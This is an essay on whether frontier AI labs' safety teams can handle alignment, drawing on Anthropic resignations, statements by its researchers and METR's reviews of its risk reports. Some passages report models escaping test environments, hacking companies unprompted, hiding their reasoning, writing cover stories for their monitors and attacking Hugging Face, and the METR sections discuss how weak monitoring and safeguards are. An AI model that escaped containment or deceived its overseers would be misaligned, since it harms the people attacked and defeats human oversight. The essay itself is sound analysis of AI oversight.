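In September 2026, two of the people who lead Anthropic's safety research said publicly that the lab's staff did not have the problem covered. If any lab's staff did, it would probably be Anthropic's, though outsiders can't reliably measure the share of its work that goes to safety. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a company focused on safety, and that it has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading labs. Jan Leike and John Schulman both chose Anthropic when they left OpenAI.

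### Three people who left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in the second week of February, warning in a public letter that "the world is in peril". CNN called the letter cryptic. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he mentioned Anthropic only vaguely and gave no reason for leaving, so the letter gives outsiders very little to check. Axios (2026) reported that one motive was to write poetry. Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work and told CNN that he had been neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards.

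Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September was more specific and drew far more attention, with his posts reaching more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. Pretraining is capabilities work, not safety research, so his exit didn't shrink any safety team. He also probably knew less about the state of alignment research than the people who run it.

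Coxon knew what the race looks like from the side that builds the models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He concluded that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right about Anthropic, hiring more people who understand the danger won't help much, because they will join the same race.

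Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team less than two weeks earlier to join METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and Coxon's posts prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He is still working on AI safety but now expects to do it from outside the labs.

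### Two people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread, saying he was speaking personally. He wrote that nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). As an example, he cited models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and hacked real companies without being asked to. He also said that more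 senior employees were more concerned.

These statements bear on the assumption more directly than any departure. Outsiders can learn from a resignation only by working out the motive, and Sharma barely gave one. Hubinger and Marks were describing the state of their own field. People who hold the assumption reason that because the labs employ safety researchers, competent people are dealing with the problem. Here, those competent people say they don't yet know how to solve the hardest part of it. Neither had quit, so nobody can attribute their statements to a grievance over leaving. They also spoke while their employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

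Wanting publicity could explain some of what executives say about extinction, but it doesn't explain well why a research lead admitted that his company has no plan.

Hubinger's 10% deserves less weight than the admission because it is one person's estimate and nobody can test it. People who fear AI are also more likely to go into safety research, which probably pushes up the estimates of those who lead it. Still, other researchers have given similar estimates. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

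The admission also concerns superintelligence, which no lab has built. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Hubinger called the risk from current models "low". Someone who trusts Anthropic with today's models can therefore cite him in support, but not as evidence that its staff know how to handle what the company is trying to build next.

### Why Anthropic builds anyway

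Anthropic has long had an answer to why people with these fears keep going. It argues that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, adds a more hopeful argument that he calls the "race to the top". He says Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, in which Amodei repeated the case in October. He listed safety measures that had cost the company commercially, such as backing California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and adding strong safeguards against biological misuse to its models. He also told Calvin that something would be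 wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily, which does not support the assumption that outsiders need not worry.

Both arguments depend on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would take its place. In the summer of 2026, that difference was hard to see. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and paused some of its training, but Axios reported that Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic has since said that it also slowed down, delaying pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Any lab can also claim to be more careful than its rivals, and if they all believe it, none of them will stop.

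Anthropic's case for building AI is a reason to think the world is better off with Anthropic in the race than if the same race happened without it. Even if Anthropic is right, that doesn't show that the labs' safety teams have the problem covered, because someone could accept the argument and still expect the race to end in disaster.

### The pledge to halt

The same reasoning led Anthropic to drop one of its main promises. AFP reported that in February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks.

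Other accounts support this. *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described the change as the removal of a core safety commitment. Calvin also included it in his list of complaints, writing that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered the list in detail. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended this change as necessary for flexibility and did not deny it.

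Anthropic still says it might stop. Its spokesperson told Axios in November that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It has also called for a collective version of the pledge, an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which is covered in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. But saying it may stop is weaker than promising to. Under the old policy, safety staff who thought the risks were out of control could point to a written commitment. Now they have to persuade the leadership that stopping is wise, even if a rival carries on.

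Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", because it has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended the omission on the same grounds.

### What METR examined

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its current models are and why. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including one it calls Model 2, which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

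Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. The argument for "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims, of which the first six carry most of the weight:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.
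2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has missed.
4. They might have severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, but the expected harm from it is low.
5. If misalignment of the kinds in claims 2 and 4 did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would be likely to prevent or limit it.
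6. If the models had the kind in claim 3, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to do so.

The remaining two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which includes examples withheld from the public version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication.

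### What METR concluded

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards.

Their criticisms help to explain the order. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so they could not put much weight on claims that the models were well aligned. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which undermines the claims about safeguards. METR already had some reason for doubt. In March, according to its *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

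The reviewers were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of "low" risk is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders can learn little from a method that would probably give the same answer whether the danger was small or moderate.

The emphasis on capabilities is bad news for anyone who relies on the safety teams. Those teams work on alignment training and safeguards, while the rest of the company is trying to remove the limits on what a model can do. If July's models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model weakens the reason for confidence unless alignment and safeguards also improve. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

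In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic had cited a staff survey with too few respondents, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Outside reviewers caught this small error in a document Anthropic had already issued.

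METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the third review, followed on 5 November. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the November work. In October, the company had announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with work computers and office space, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

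METR saw fairly little in October and published everything it wrote. It saw much more in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. Readers have to take METR's word for the most important parts, which is still better than taking Anthropic's word alone.

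### Doubts at other labs

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. AFP puts the number at more than 1,000, includes Amodei among the signatories, and says they wanted Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Many of the people assumed to have the problem covered were therefore asking the government for help with it.

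On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made public safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

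The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how opinion divides among thousands of staff. But neither company disputes the account in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

A safety team that blocks a launch, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra, protects the public from that model only if it can also control what the model does in-house. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and in its risk report Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If the labs start keeping their best models to themselves, independent researchers will also have fewer chances to find faults in those models.

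The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index gives a similar picture from outside the labs, with a top grade of D+ for existential safety. The leading labs do much better on procedure. In grades that Axios reported, apparently from an earlier edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment, and governance and accountability. METR's reviews suggest that grades for procedure and existential safety can differ this much because a company can publish a long and candid risk report without having the evidence to rule out the risk.

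State laws are starting to give outsiders ways to check on labs without the labs' consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and from 1 January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, but the audits begin only in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.
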